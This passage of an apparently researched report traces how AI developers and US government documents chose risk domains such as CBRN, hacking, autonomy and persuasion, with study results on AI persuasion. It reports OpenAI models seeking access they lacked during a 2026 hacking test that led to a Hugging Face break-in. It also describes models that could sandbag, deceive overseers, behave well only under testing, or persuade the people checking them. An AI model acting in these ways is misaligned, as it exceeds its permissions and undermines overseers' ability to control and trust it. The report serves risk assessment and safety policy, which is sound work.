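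The record on action is weaker. Anthropic says it originally chose its trigger because it wanted some threshold in place, so the trigger was closer to a placeholder than a carefully positioned tripwire. When the company decided the level was too low, it removed the automatic consequence. It may have been right about the level, but a developer that can change its own threshold whenever the threshold seems inconvenient gives outsiders little assurance. OpenAI's "High" level for self-improvement is closer to a tripwire. OpenAI explained that it would need large investments in safety and security by the time a model reached "Critical", so it had to have made good progress on them by "High".

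OpenAI also argued in its 2025 framework that past experience is an important guide to existing risks, but that a new type of severe risk may call for significant safeguards against harms that have never happened. This principle is sound for irreversible events, but it doesn't help a company choose which of the many such harms to prepare for. To make that choice, developers still relied on Omohundro, Bostrom and Carlsmith's argument about goals.

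The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 gave the argument some support. OpenAI's models sought access they did not have because it was useful for a narrow goal, much as Omohundro's chess robot would. But they were taking a hacking test, which may have made them more likely to hack, and they were trying to improve their score, not to survive.

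## How did persuasion join the list, and why did some developers drop it?

Autonomy stayed on developers' lists even though early models were bad at acting alone. Language models, by contrast, were good at persuasion early, and researchers could measure it on real people. OpenAI held back a model as early as 2019 over fears of machine-written propaganda. Yet only two of the twelve company policies that METR compared in 2025 cover persuasion.

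### Holding back GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The model could write several coherent paragraphs from a short prompt, though on popular subjects only about half its attempts were reasonable. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the malicious uses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam and phishing. In each case the danger was that deceptive text would become cheap to produce. OpenAI released a much smaller version and withheld the full model.

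The company called this an experiment and wasn't sure the decision was right. It knew other researchers could reproduce the model, so the most it could gain was time for discussion. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model nine months after the announcement.

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that, in the meantime, OpenAI staff watched public forums with a history of spreading disinformation. They found people talking about misusing GPT-2 but nobody doing it on a significant scale. The talk, which they attributed to news coverage of the launch, had declined by mid-May. This was reassuring about amateurs, but it was much weaker evidence about governments, which don't plan their propaganda on public forums.

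Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, two researchers at Cornell University, tested GPT-2's writing on readers. They gave the model the opening of a real New York Times article, let it write the rest and picked the most readable results. People found the samples from a mid-sized version credible about 66% of the time, and those from the two largest versions around 75% of the time, which was statistically similar to real articles. In a follow-up with samples that were not hand-picked, readers who noticed inaccuracies often excused them because the story sounded plausible. Kreps and McCain measured whether people believed a text, but not whether it changed their minds about anything else.

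### From false content to changed minds

Two years later, Buchanan, Lohn and colleagues (2021) at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tested GPT-3, the next model in the series, on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns. Five were mainly about producing text, such as rewriting a news story with a slant or inventing a conspiracy theory. The sixth was to change people's views. According to CSET's *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, the share of survey respondents who opposed sanctions on China doubled after they read five short messages. GPT-3 wrote the messages but people selected them, so the effect was not due to the model alone.

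CSET's main conclusion was still that a person working with GPT-3 could produce decent propaganda in far greater quantities than before. Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) reported that the researchers did not think any existing system could replace the whole of the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation that tried to influence the 2016 US election. They also thought the best defence was to go after fake accounts and other means of spreading messages, because machine-written text was hard to recognise. That is largely a job for social media companies, and a developer can't do much of it by testing a model before release.

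Other researchers compared machine-written appeals with human ones. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 review that found AI no more persuasive than people on average, and a 2021 debating system that could not match professional debaters. Later chatbots, which could respond to a person's objections, did about as well as crowd workers or better. Such comparisons measure changes in readers' opinions, which a true message can produce as well as a false one.

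OpenAI made the same change in its own categories. In the GPT-4 system card of March 2023 the heading was "Disinformation and influence operations". By December it was "Persuasion", which OpenAI defined as risks from convincing people to change their beliefs or act on them. The definition covers conversations as well as finished texts and does not require the content to be false. OpenAI's worry was cost. Strong persuasion is rare because it takes human effort, such as a one-to-one conversation or a polished podcast, and a model could supply it for almost nothing. The company set four levels:

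| Level | How persuasive the model is | Why OpenAI drew the line there |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Like a low-quality article | Such articles are common and have little effect |
| Medium | Like typical human content, such as a newspaper op-ed or a talk with a randomly chosen person | It would resemble hiring a large, cheap, moderately skilled workforce for politics, marketing or scams |
| High | Like a "country-wide change agent" | It could dramatically affect elections |
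| Critical | Able to get almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest | It could be a weapon for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

Under this framework, OpenAI could release a model only if it rated "Medium" or lower with safeguards in place. The persuasion scale jumps from an average person to someone who can sway a whole country. A laboratory can compare a model with ordinary writers, but it can't easily show that a model would have the influence of a national leader, which depends on fame, trust and reach. OpenAI acknowledged that its levels in all four categories were speculative.

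### Why OpenAI took persuasion out

OpenAI dropped persuasion when it rewrote the framework in April 2025. A risk had to pass five tests to be tracked, and OpenAI did not say in its announcement which of them persuasion had failed.

Some developers are more likely to have dropped persuasion because its harms seemed less severe and slower to develop than because it was hard to measure. A propaganda campaign could corrupt an election without coming near the deaths or financial damage that OpenAI counts as severe harm. Opinions also usually shift gradually, which gives opponents, journalists and platforms time to respond. As for measurement, researchers can observe persuasion's effect on people directly, whereas biology trials have to use harmless stand-ins.

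OpenAI did not make persuasion one of its research categories either. It relies instead on its Model Spec (its published rules for how its models should behave) and on measures that mostly take effect after release. Acting after release suits influence operations fairly well, since the harm depends on who spreads the messages and to whom, as the Georgetown researchers had argued. But under the framework, no level of persuasive skill now triggers extra safeguards before a model goes on sale.

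OpenAI's old rule on persuasion was probably not about to block a launch when the company removed the category. Its models had already reached "Medium", the highest rating at which it allowed release, so the timing might look suspicious, but "High" was far above "Medium".

### Why Google DeepMind added manipulation

Google DeepMind, by contrast, had no persuasion domain in its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* of May 2024, but added a threshold for "harmful manipulation" in September 2025. A model reaches this threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably result.

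The company said it added the threshold because it had done the research. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the threshold put into practice the company's earlier work on how generative AI manipulates people. A representative also told Axios that the company had developed new tests (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Some of the people behind the tests had been interested in the subject for years. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) thanks Laura Weidinger and Will Hawkins, who both worked on the 2021 DeepMind taxonomy that listed disinformation among its risks.

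King distinguishes rational persuasion, which uses facts to help people choose what is in their interest, from manipulation, which exploits emotional or cognitive weaknesses to get them to make harmful choices. OpenAI's 2023 definition made no such distinction, so a model that persuaded patients to take useful medicine would have scored as highly as one that persuaded them not to.

The company's researchers ran nine studies with more than 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India. They told the model to manipulate some participants, steered it less explicitly with others, and compared both groups with one that had no AI. Participants made simulated investments or chose dietary supplements. The AI was least effective on health, and success in one area did not predict success in another. A developer therefore can't rely on one general score for manipulation, which makes a threshold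 harder to apply. King also warned that people's behaviour in a laboratory may not predict what they do outside it.

Google DeepMind calls its manipulation threshold "exploratory" in both *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) and *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). It recommends the same basic security for a highly manipulative model as for one that helps with cyberattacks. It argues against stronger protection because the harm would develop more slowly and society could defend itself. OpenAI's requirement that a risk be immediate or impossible to remedy suggests that this slowness may also be why it has no threshold for persuasion.

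The European Union defines harm more broadly. Under its AI Act, systemic risks include damage to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, so a manipulated election can count without being measured in deaths or dollars. Its code of practice names harmful manipulation as one of these risks. A company can therefore leave persuasion out of its own policy and still have to assess it for Europe. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a blog post from the research organisation GovAI, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have published separate documents for their legal obligations in Europe and California. Companies may now have to assess more domains than their main frameworks list.

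### AI against expert persuaders

The best evidence on how well models persuade came after these decisions. Researchers from the University of Oxford and Britain's AI Security Institute ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. Participants were randomly assigned a human or an AI persuader and were not told which. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

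Hackenburg and colleagues tried hard to find people who could win. They offered prizes of up to £1,000 and recruited increasingly skilled opponents:

| Persuaders | Preparation | Average shift compared with control, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 people recruited online | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | The issues a week in advance | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About three hours of practice | 7.2 |
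| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | About eight hours of paid research, plus practice | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About eight more hours with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
| AI models from four companies | Instructions to provide information | 13 to 14 |

The AI wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims in each of its conversations fell from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were poor at telling accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

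This helps explain why persuasion is an awkward domain for developers. The skill that persuaded people was supplying a lot of relevant information quickly, which customers also want from a chatbot. A developer can train a model to refuse questions about nerve agents with little effect on most users, but it can't train a model to stop making good arguments without making it less useful to them.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence. So the AI influenced what people did as well as their opinions, although giving away part of a £1 bonus is very different from changing a vote.

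Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers, and a political campaign would struggle to hold most voters' attention for 14 minutes.

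On OpenAI's old scale, models that beat champion debaters are well past the level of a "randomly chosen person", but the experiments don't show that they reach the next level, someone who can sway a country. The fading effects support Google DeepMind's view that the harm is slow. However, Hackenburg and colleagues point out that an AI could use the same skill to influence the people who check it, which might take only one well-timed conversation.

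The institute withheld most of the transcripts, partly to protect participants' privacy and partly because someone could use conversations labelled with their effects to train a more persuasive model. The researchers did not test whether repeated conversations would make the changes last, though many people now talk to the same chatbot every week.

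## How did developers turn these concerns into lists of capabilities to test?

In February 2023, the month before OpenAI released GPT-4, researchers met for a one-day workshop on testing AI models for dangerous capabilities. Jade Leung of OpenAI was one of its three organisers. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, published in May 2023, Shevlane and colleagues credited discussions at the workshop and at an online session that February. They listed nine dangerous capabilities for developers to look for.

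The 21 authors included staff from all three companies that published the first frontier safety frameworks, with ten from Google DeepMind, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. Another author, Paul Christiano, had founded ARC, which tested GPT-4 for self-replication. The rest came from universities and policy research groups.

### The nine capabilities

- Cyber-offense: finding flaws in software or hardware, exploiting them and avoiding detection.
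- Deception: telling believable lies and keeping track of what to hide.
- Persuasion and manipulation: changing what people believe, even towards falsehoods, and getting them to do things they otherwise wouldn't.
- Political strategy: planning how to gain and use political influence among many competing actors.
- Weapons acquisition: gaining access to existing weapons or helping to build new ones, such as a biological weapon.
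- Long-horizon planning: carrying out plans with many dependent steps and adjusting when something goes wrong.
- AI development: building AI systems with dangerous capabilities, or making the people who build them much more productive.
- Situational awareness: knowing that it is a model, and whether people are training it, testing it or using it.
- Self-proliferation: escaping, earning money and running other AI systems on rented computers.

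Most of these capabilities would help someone gain influence or threaten security. Situational awareness is instead on the list because a misaligned model could use it to behave well during tests and badly afterwards. Shevlane and colleagues left out general skills, such as browsing the web, although these would help with almost everything on the list. They did not claim the list was complete, and expected the most dangerous situations to involve several capabilities together. A model might not need all of them itself, because a user or hired workers could supply a missing skill.

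The list has a single entry for all weapons, with a biological weapon given only as an example. In later frameworks, weapons became the largest and most detailed subject, while several other entries shrank or disappeared.

Besides deaths and economic damage, the paper's definition of extreme risk included severe disruption of the social and political order, such as a war between states, a significant erosion in the quality of public discourse, or a widespread loss of power by the public and governments. Persuasion and political strategy fit this part of the definition much better than the part about deaths.

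The paper set aside two types of risk. Structural risks depend heavily on how AI interacts with society, politics and the economy, so testing a model reveals less about them. Risks from incompetence arise when a model does an important job badly, and the researchers thought that existing tests of accuracy and reliability would be most relevant there. Either type could still cause great harm. A badly designed AI system controlling a power grid, for example, could kill many people. The nine capabilities therefore cover dangers that new tests of a model might reveal, rather than every way AI could cause a catastrophe.

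The researchers also wanted developers to test whether a model tends to use its abilities harmfully, and expected these tests to be harder to build than tests of ability. The first frameworks relied mostly on ability tests.

### The first scores at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind was already testing models for manipulation in early 2023. In one game, "Make-me-say", the model had to get a person who didn't know the rules to say a particular word. Mary Phuong, one of the 21 authors, led that project.

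In March 2024 Phuong and her colleagues published *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, a set of tests of the company's Gemini 1.0 models. They covered four areas:

- Persuasion and deception: paid participants talked with a chatbot that tried, for example, to convince them of something false, or to get them to click a link without revealing that this was its aim.
- Cybersecurity: the models attempted capture-the-flag tasks and looked for flaws in code.
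- Self-proliferation: agents tried tasks that an escaping model might need to complete, much as in ARC's tests.
- Self-reasoning: agents needed to notice and change something about their own software, such as a limit on how much text they could read at once.

The team found no strong dangerous capabilities but reported early warning signs. The models did best at persuasion and deception. They solved some of the easier hacking tasks but failed the hardest set. The agents mostly struggled with self-proliferation and self-reasoning.

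These results are useful mainly as a starting point, because models from 2025 and 2026 did far better on tests of hacking, persuasion and replication.

### The first three frameworks

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, arranged safeguards in AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. A model would need the third level if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with tools such as search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of autonomous replication. Anthropic's main example of misuse was someone making a biological weapon. The policy began with the two routes to harm in the May paper, misuse by people and action by the model itself, rather than a long list of capabilities.

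OpenAI (2023) described its plans that October in an update for Britain's AI Safety Summit. It avoided the name "Responsible Scaling Policy" because a model can become much more capable without a significant increase in scale, for example through better algorithms. A policy tied to scale might miss such a model.

The list was still unsettled. OpenAI planned to track "chemical and biological threats" in one passage and all of CBRN in another. It described the fourth category once as autonomy and once as autonomous replication and adaptation. OpenAI also described its GPT-4 testing more narrowly than in March, when the system card had covered twelve areas. The update named four "frontier risks" that outside testers had examined: CBRN weapons, hacking, tool use and self-replication. Persuasion was not among them, although OpenAI planned to track it.

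The weapons category was already affecting tests of other products. OpenAI had specialists test whether its image generator, DALL·E 3, could help with each of the four types of CBRN weapon. They found minimal risk, partly because its pictures were inaccurate on these subjects. An image generator is unlikely to help with a nuclear weapon, so OpenAI was probably applying this check to its products generally by then.

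In December, Mądry (2023) told senators that OpenAI wanted to replace hypothetical scenarios with measurements and data-driven predictions (*Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*). He called one of the four priorities "individualized persuasion", a narrower phrase than the one the framework used later that month.

OpenAI gave three reasons in the framework for dividing catastrophic risk into categories:

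- Testers may get more out of a model by adapting it to one field, for instance with extra training or specially written prompts. Abilities also improve at different speeds, so a rise in any one category could trigger action without waiting for the others.
- Specialists in each field could design the tests and monitoring.
- Safeguards could be specific to a field, which would reduce the need for "broader, more disruptive actions".

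These are good reasons to test each field separately, but they don't explain why OpenAI chose these four, since they would apply just as well to a list that included mass surveillance or conventional explosives.

OpenAI came closer to explaining its list in two other remarks. It acknowledged that the risks overlapped and said it had grouped some of them for "operational efficiencies" and because it wanted "a relatively compact set". It also said it had tried to find the "minimal set of 'tripwires'" required for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision.

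If the tripwire argument is right, every such catastrophe must involve hacking, CBRN weapons, persuasion or autonomy, so testing for these four would give some warning of all of them. This is plausible for a terrorist attack or a model's escape. It is much less plausible for the structural and incompetence risks that Shevlane and colleagues had set aside, since a model could fail at running a hospital or a power grid without being good at any of the four. OpenAI did not publish the scenarios it had considered, so readers could not check whether the set was minimal or complete.

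Developers had a practical reason to keep the list short. OpenAI promised to repeat its tests whenever a model's effective compute more than doubled, and each category needed its own experts, tests and safeguards. A company that tracked thirty risks might test all of them badly. But a danger that takes a lot of work to test may still be serious.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* followed in May 2024. It defined "critical capability levels", at which a model might pose a severe risk without extra safeguards, in four domains: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity, and machine learning research and development. The company chose these domains because its early analysis suggested they were the most likely to lead to severe harm.

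Two months before Google DeepMind published its framework, its researchers published tests in four areas. Only hacking and self-proliferation (now under autonomy) clearly carried over. The framework added biology and AI research, and left out persuasion, where the Gemini models had done best. Google DeepMind seems to have chosen areas based more on how severe it judged the harm could be than on which tests it had already published.

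### What happened to the nine

The table compares the nine capabilities with three later lists. "Research" marks OpenAI's research categories, which it studies but tracks less closely than its other categories.

| Capability, May 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-offense | Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity |
| Deception | Merged into persuasion | No separate domain | Research, under undermining safeguards |
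| Persuasion and manipulation | Persuasion | None | Removed |
| Political strategy | None | None | None |
| Weapons acquisition | CBRN | Biosecurity | Biological and chemical; nuclear and radiological under research |
| Long-horizon planning | Partly covered by model autonomy | Partly covered by autonomy | Research, as long-range autonomy |
| AI development | Merged into model autonomy | Machine learning research and development | AI self-improvement |
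| Situational awareness | None | None | Partly covered by research on sandbagging |
| Self-proliferation | Merged into model autonomy | Autonomy | Research, as autonomous replication and adaptation |

Hacking stayed almost unchanged in the three lists. Developers dropped conventional weapons from the weapons acquisition category and added detail on the other weapons. The clearest omission is political strategy, which has no category in any of the lists. Shevlane and colleagues had suggested forecasting contests on world affairs as one way to measure it, but forecasting well is far short of having political power, and a developer might struggle to decide what safeguard a high score should trigger.

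Grouping capabilities into one category also meant that dropping the category affected all of them. In 2023 OpenAI tested deception and social engineering as part of persuasion. When it dropped persuasion, it listed deception instead as one way a model might undermine its own safeguards. The earlier category was mostly about convincing the public, while the later one includes deceiving the people and systems that supervise the model.

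Situational awareness went through a similar change, and the concern is now mainly whether the other tests can be trusted. OpenAI's 2025 research list includes sandbagging. If OpenAI can't draw out a model's full ability, it will assume a cautious upper estimate of that ability.

### How the first three revised their lists

In a February 2025 progress report for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) announced that it was revising its framework, including the thresholds. The new version, released in April, cut the tracked categories from four to three and added five research categories, which carry fewer obligations. In 2023 OpenAI had expected that it would need to expand the list as it learned more, and the list did grow, but only in the research categories.

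OpenAI's new definition of severe harm sets a lower threshold for deaths than the May 2023 paper, but it leaves out damage to the social and political order. OpenAI cited this definition when it explained that persuasion did not fit its criteria. It said it demoted nuclear risk because nobody can study that risk fully without classified information.

The thresholds changed too, and the change for biology went in the opposite direction from the change for hacking:

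| Level | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, High | Helps people with basic training to create a threat, or enables an expert to develop a new one | Helps people with a basic relevant background to create a known threat |
| Biology, Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, helps anyone to create a known one, or does the whole job with laboratory tools | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does the whole job with laboratory tools |
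| Cyber, High | Develops attacks on well-protected targets by itself, or carries out an attack from a detailed strategy | Removes obstacles to attacking on a large scale, for instance by automating attacks on reasonably well-protected targets |
| Cyber, Critical | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in all software, or devises and carries out new attacks from a general goal | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or devises and carries out new attacks from a general goal |

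In 2025 OpenAI somewhat lowered the ability a model needed to reach the upper levels for hacking. For biology, it removed an early warning. In 2023 it had rated a model "High" for enabling a weak but new threat, which it treated as a sign that catastrophic ones might follow. In 2025 a new threat counted only if it was highly dangerous, and a model that enabled one was rated "Critical". The change follows from the company's new definitions, under which "High" means that a model worsens existing dangers and "Critical" means that it opens up a new kind. These definitions make the scale easier to understand, but a model that helps experts make mildly dangerous new organisms may now reach neither level.

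OpenAI also dropped the levels "Low" and "Medium" because they had played no practical part in its work. It allowed itself to relax safeguards in a category if a rival released a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. To do so, OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival.

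In May 2026 OpenAI added a second list in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and Europe. The list covers cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The framework's definition of severe risk includes single incidents on the scale that California's law sets. OpenAI (2026) said its older framework was still the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

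Much of the new document matches the old one. The thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, for example, are the old "High" and "Critical" levels, renamed Tier 2 and Tier 3. The new document covers harmful manipulation again but sets no tiers for it, and OpenAI still prefers to address it by monitoring how people use a released model. OpenAI does set tiers for loss of control, but calls them exploratory except where they concern self-improvement. The company therefore tracks three domains by its own choice and reports on four for regulators, and the extra subjects are much less developed.

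### OpenAI's August 2026 pause

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Its framework required it to halt further development at that level. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its AI development over safety concerns.

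OpenAI stopped only some of its work. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), it paused about two weeks of training intended to prepare models for release, and held back its largest planned training run and a significant share of its work on Astra and hacking. This is evidence for the tripwire approach, because a threshold written years in advance led the company to interrupt major work. But OpenAI itself decided how much work "halt" covered.

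On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, with help from outside organisations, because it no longer suited the systems the company was building. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI had expected to update its rules before any of its models reached "Critical". On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached that level for hacking, while still linking to the April 2025 version.

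OpenAI was already tracking hacking before the break-in at Hugging Face, so a longer list of domains would not have prevented it. The problem was that the company was not closely monitoring the models while it tested them. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said OpenAI had underestimated what they could do, The Next Web reported. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring throughout one stage of training for its most capable models. The system is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour and adds about 20% to the computing power needed.

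OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, arranges safeguards by stage in a model's life. The company isolates models during research, tests their alignment and monitors their behaviour during internal use, and also guards against misuse after release. These safeguards can catch a model that misbehaves in a way no domain covers, but the company still needs domains to decide how much protection a model requires.

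It is less clear who will maintain the list. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

Anthropic's list changed most in October 2024, when AI research automation replaced replication as the main threshold for autonomy. Google DeepMind widened biosecurity to CBRN in February 2025, dropped autonomy as a separate domain, and added measures against models that might deceive their overseers. It added harmful manipulation in September 2025.

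### The later frameworks

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published frameworks in February 2025, and xAI published a draft. At the Seoul summit the previous May, all four had promised to publish frameworks by the Paris summit in February.

| Company | Main domains in the first version |
|---|---|
| Meta | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological weapons |
| Microsoft | CBRN weapons; offensive cyber operations; advanced autonomy |
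| Amazon | CBRN weapons; offensive cyber operations; automated AI research |
| xAI | Malicious use, including CBRN and cyber weapons; loss of control |

None of these companies had an author on the May 2023 paper. All four covered weapons and hacking, and none made persuasion a separate domain. Meta left out autonomy, Amazon included only research automation, and the other two covered autonomy in broader terms.

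### How far did companies copy one another?

OpenAI's own documents show some of the borrowing. In its first framework, OpenAI credited other organisations for publishing Responsible Scaling Policies. In a footnote to the second, it noted that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel those in Anthropic's policy. Its 2026 document for regulators draws on METR's original proposal for such policies.

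OpenAI also acknowledged that Meta had partly inspired its five criteria for tracking a risk. Meta's framework asked whether an outcome was plausible, catastrophic, net new (impossible with existing tools), and instantaneous or irremediable. Two months later, OpenAI used nearly the same criteria for risks, replacing "catastrophic" with "severe" and adding "measurable". Meta used its criteria to arrive at a list of two domains. OpenAI shortened its own list when it adopted similar criteria, dropping persuasion and most of autonomy. The criteria may have caused those cuts, or OpenAI may have already wanted to make them and found criteria that justified them. Its published reasons are consistent with either explanation.

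Other shared terms are less conclusive. Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels", and Amazon uses "critical capability thresholds". OpenAI's 2026 document has the same title as Microsoft's 2025 document. Companies that read each other's policies would pick up such phrases without necessarily adopting the reasoning behind them.

The people overlapped as well. Allan Dafoe, listed last on the May 2023 paper, also worked on Google DeepMind's 2024 tests and helped announce its framework. Jack Clark, the paper's Anthropic author, had previously worked at OpenAI. Jan Leike, whom OpenAI named its head of alignment in the October 2023 update, moved to Anthropic the following year. Companies that hire from the same small group can end up with similar lists even if nobody consults a rival's document.

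AI research automation shows how hard it is to separate these explanations. Google DeepMind made it a domain in May 2024, Anthropic gave it a threshold that October, and OpenAI made it a separate category in April 2025. The later companies may have copied the earlier ones, but all three could also have been working from the same earlier idea, because "AI development" was already one of the nine capabilities listed in 2023 and OpenAI had included it under autonomy that December. OpenAI's first framework explains where it had put deception, replication and AI research, which suggests that its staff were working from a longer list, and two of their colleagues had co-written such a list.

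The May 2023 paper partly described work already under way. Shevlane and colleagues cited the GPT-4 tests for hacking, chemical purchases and self-replication as early examples of what they were recommending. OpenAI had recruited its first testers well before the workshop, so its choice of areas influenced the paper. Two of its employees also helped to write the paper, which other companies could then consult.

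The evidence that companies copied each other is strongest for the form of their frameworks, such as thresholds, reports and criteria, where they used similar language and sometimes credited each other, and weaker for the domains. If the later companies had simply copied an existing list, most would probably have included the same version of autonomy, and at least one might have kept persuasion. They agreed closely only on weapons and hacking, which governments had also been asking about since 2023.

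## Which risks did US government documents name, from 2023 on?

In July 2023, before any AI developer had published a frontier safety framework, seven companies agreed with the White House on five areas to test: biological, chemical and radiological weapons; hacking; the use of tools; self-replication; and societal risks such as bias. The main federal documents since then have all included hacking, but most of the other risks appear in only some of them. None of them listed persuasion as something to test. Under an executive order of June 2026, the government uses only a model's hacking ability to decide whether to ask to examine it before release.

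The table compares what each text told companies or agencies to test, monitor or report. Executive Order 14110 has two columns because it contained two lists, one in its definition of the models it covered and one in its temporary reporting rules.

| Risk | Commitments, July 2023 | Order 14110, definition, Oct 2023 | Order 14110, reporting, Oct 2023 | Memorandum, Oct 2024 | Order 14409, June 2026 | Accord, Sept 2026 |
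|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Radiological weapons | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Nuclear weapons | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Tool use | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Loss of human control | Self-replication | Evading control by deception | Self-replication | Autonomous malicious behaviour | No | Unintended hacking by models |
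| Bias and discrimination | Yes | No | No | "As appropriate" | No | No |
| Persuasion | No | No | No | No | No | No |

### The July 2023 commitments

Officials and companies worked out the commitments in private. In May 2023 Vice President Harris met the heads of Alphabet (Google's parent company), Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. On 21 July President Biden announced commitments from those four companies and from Amazon, Meta and the chatbot start-up Inflection.

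The published text does not show who proposed each area, but OpenAI's GPT-4 system card, released four months earlier, probably influenced the list. All five areas have counterparts among the card's twelve, and some of the wording is similar. For example, the card has a heading for "interactions with other systems", and the commitments cover "system interaction and tool use". The card also has a heading for disinformation and influence operations, which none of the five areas covers.

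In *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, the White House's full text of the commitments, the companies promise to give the five areas "significant attention" when they red-team new models. For hacking, they would look at whether a model helps people find and exploit software flaws, but the text adds that such abilities could be useful for defence and might belong in a product. Tool use includes controlling physical systems, which no major developer has since made a separate domain.

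The promises about testing applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released, so the companies did not have to test products already on sale. Officials described the commitments as "only a first step" towards binding rules.

The companies addressed concern about deceptive content in a separate promise to develop watermarks or other ways to show that AI had made a picture, video or sound recording. The promise did not cover text, although OpenAI's worries about persuasion that year were largely about written messages and conversations.

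Eight more companies, including Adobe, IBM and Nvidia, joined in September 2023. Their version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, lists the same five areas, but companies agreed to consider them only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". A company that made only image software could reasonably skip the test for self-replication. Each company also now compared a new model with its own best model instead of the industry's, so companies behind the leaders had models to test too.

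### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Unlike the commitments, it required companies to report to the government, under a law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. The requirement applied to "dual-use foundation models". The definition, in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), covers large general-purpose models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. It gives three examples:

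- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use CBRN weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting flaws in a wide range of targets;
- evading human control or oversight "through means of deception or obfuscation".

A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards, because officials cared about what it could do without them.

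The White House had summarised the July risks as biological, cybersecurity and societal. The October definition replaced societal risks with loss of control and added nuclear weapons. Biden's order still dealt with discrimination, but as a civil rights problem in areas such as hiring, housing and health care.

The order's definition names the evasion of human control instead of self-replication and tool use. This is a different danger, since a model could mislead its overseers without leaving its developer's computers. The definition concerns deception of overseers, not of the public, so it does not cover persuasion in OpenAI's sense. The order's opening mentions disinformation as a social harm, but the definition omits it.

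Self-replication and tool use remained in the reporting rules. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, wrote guidance on red teaming, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on four subjects: help for non-state groups seeking biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons were not on this list.

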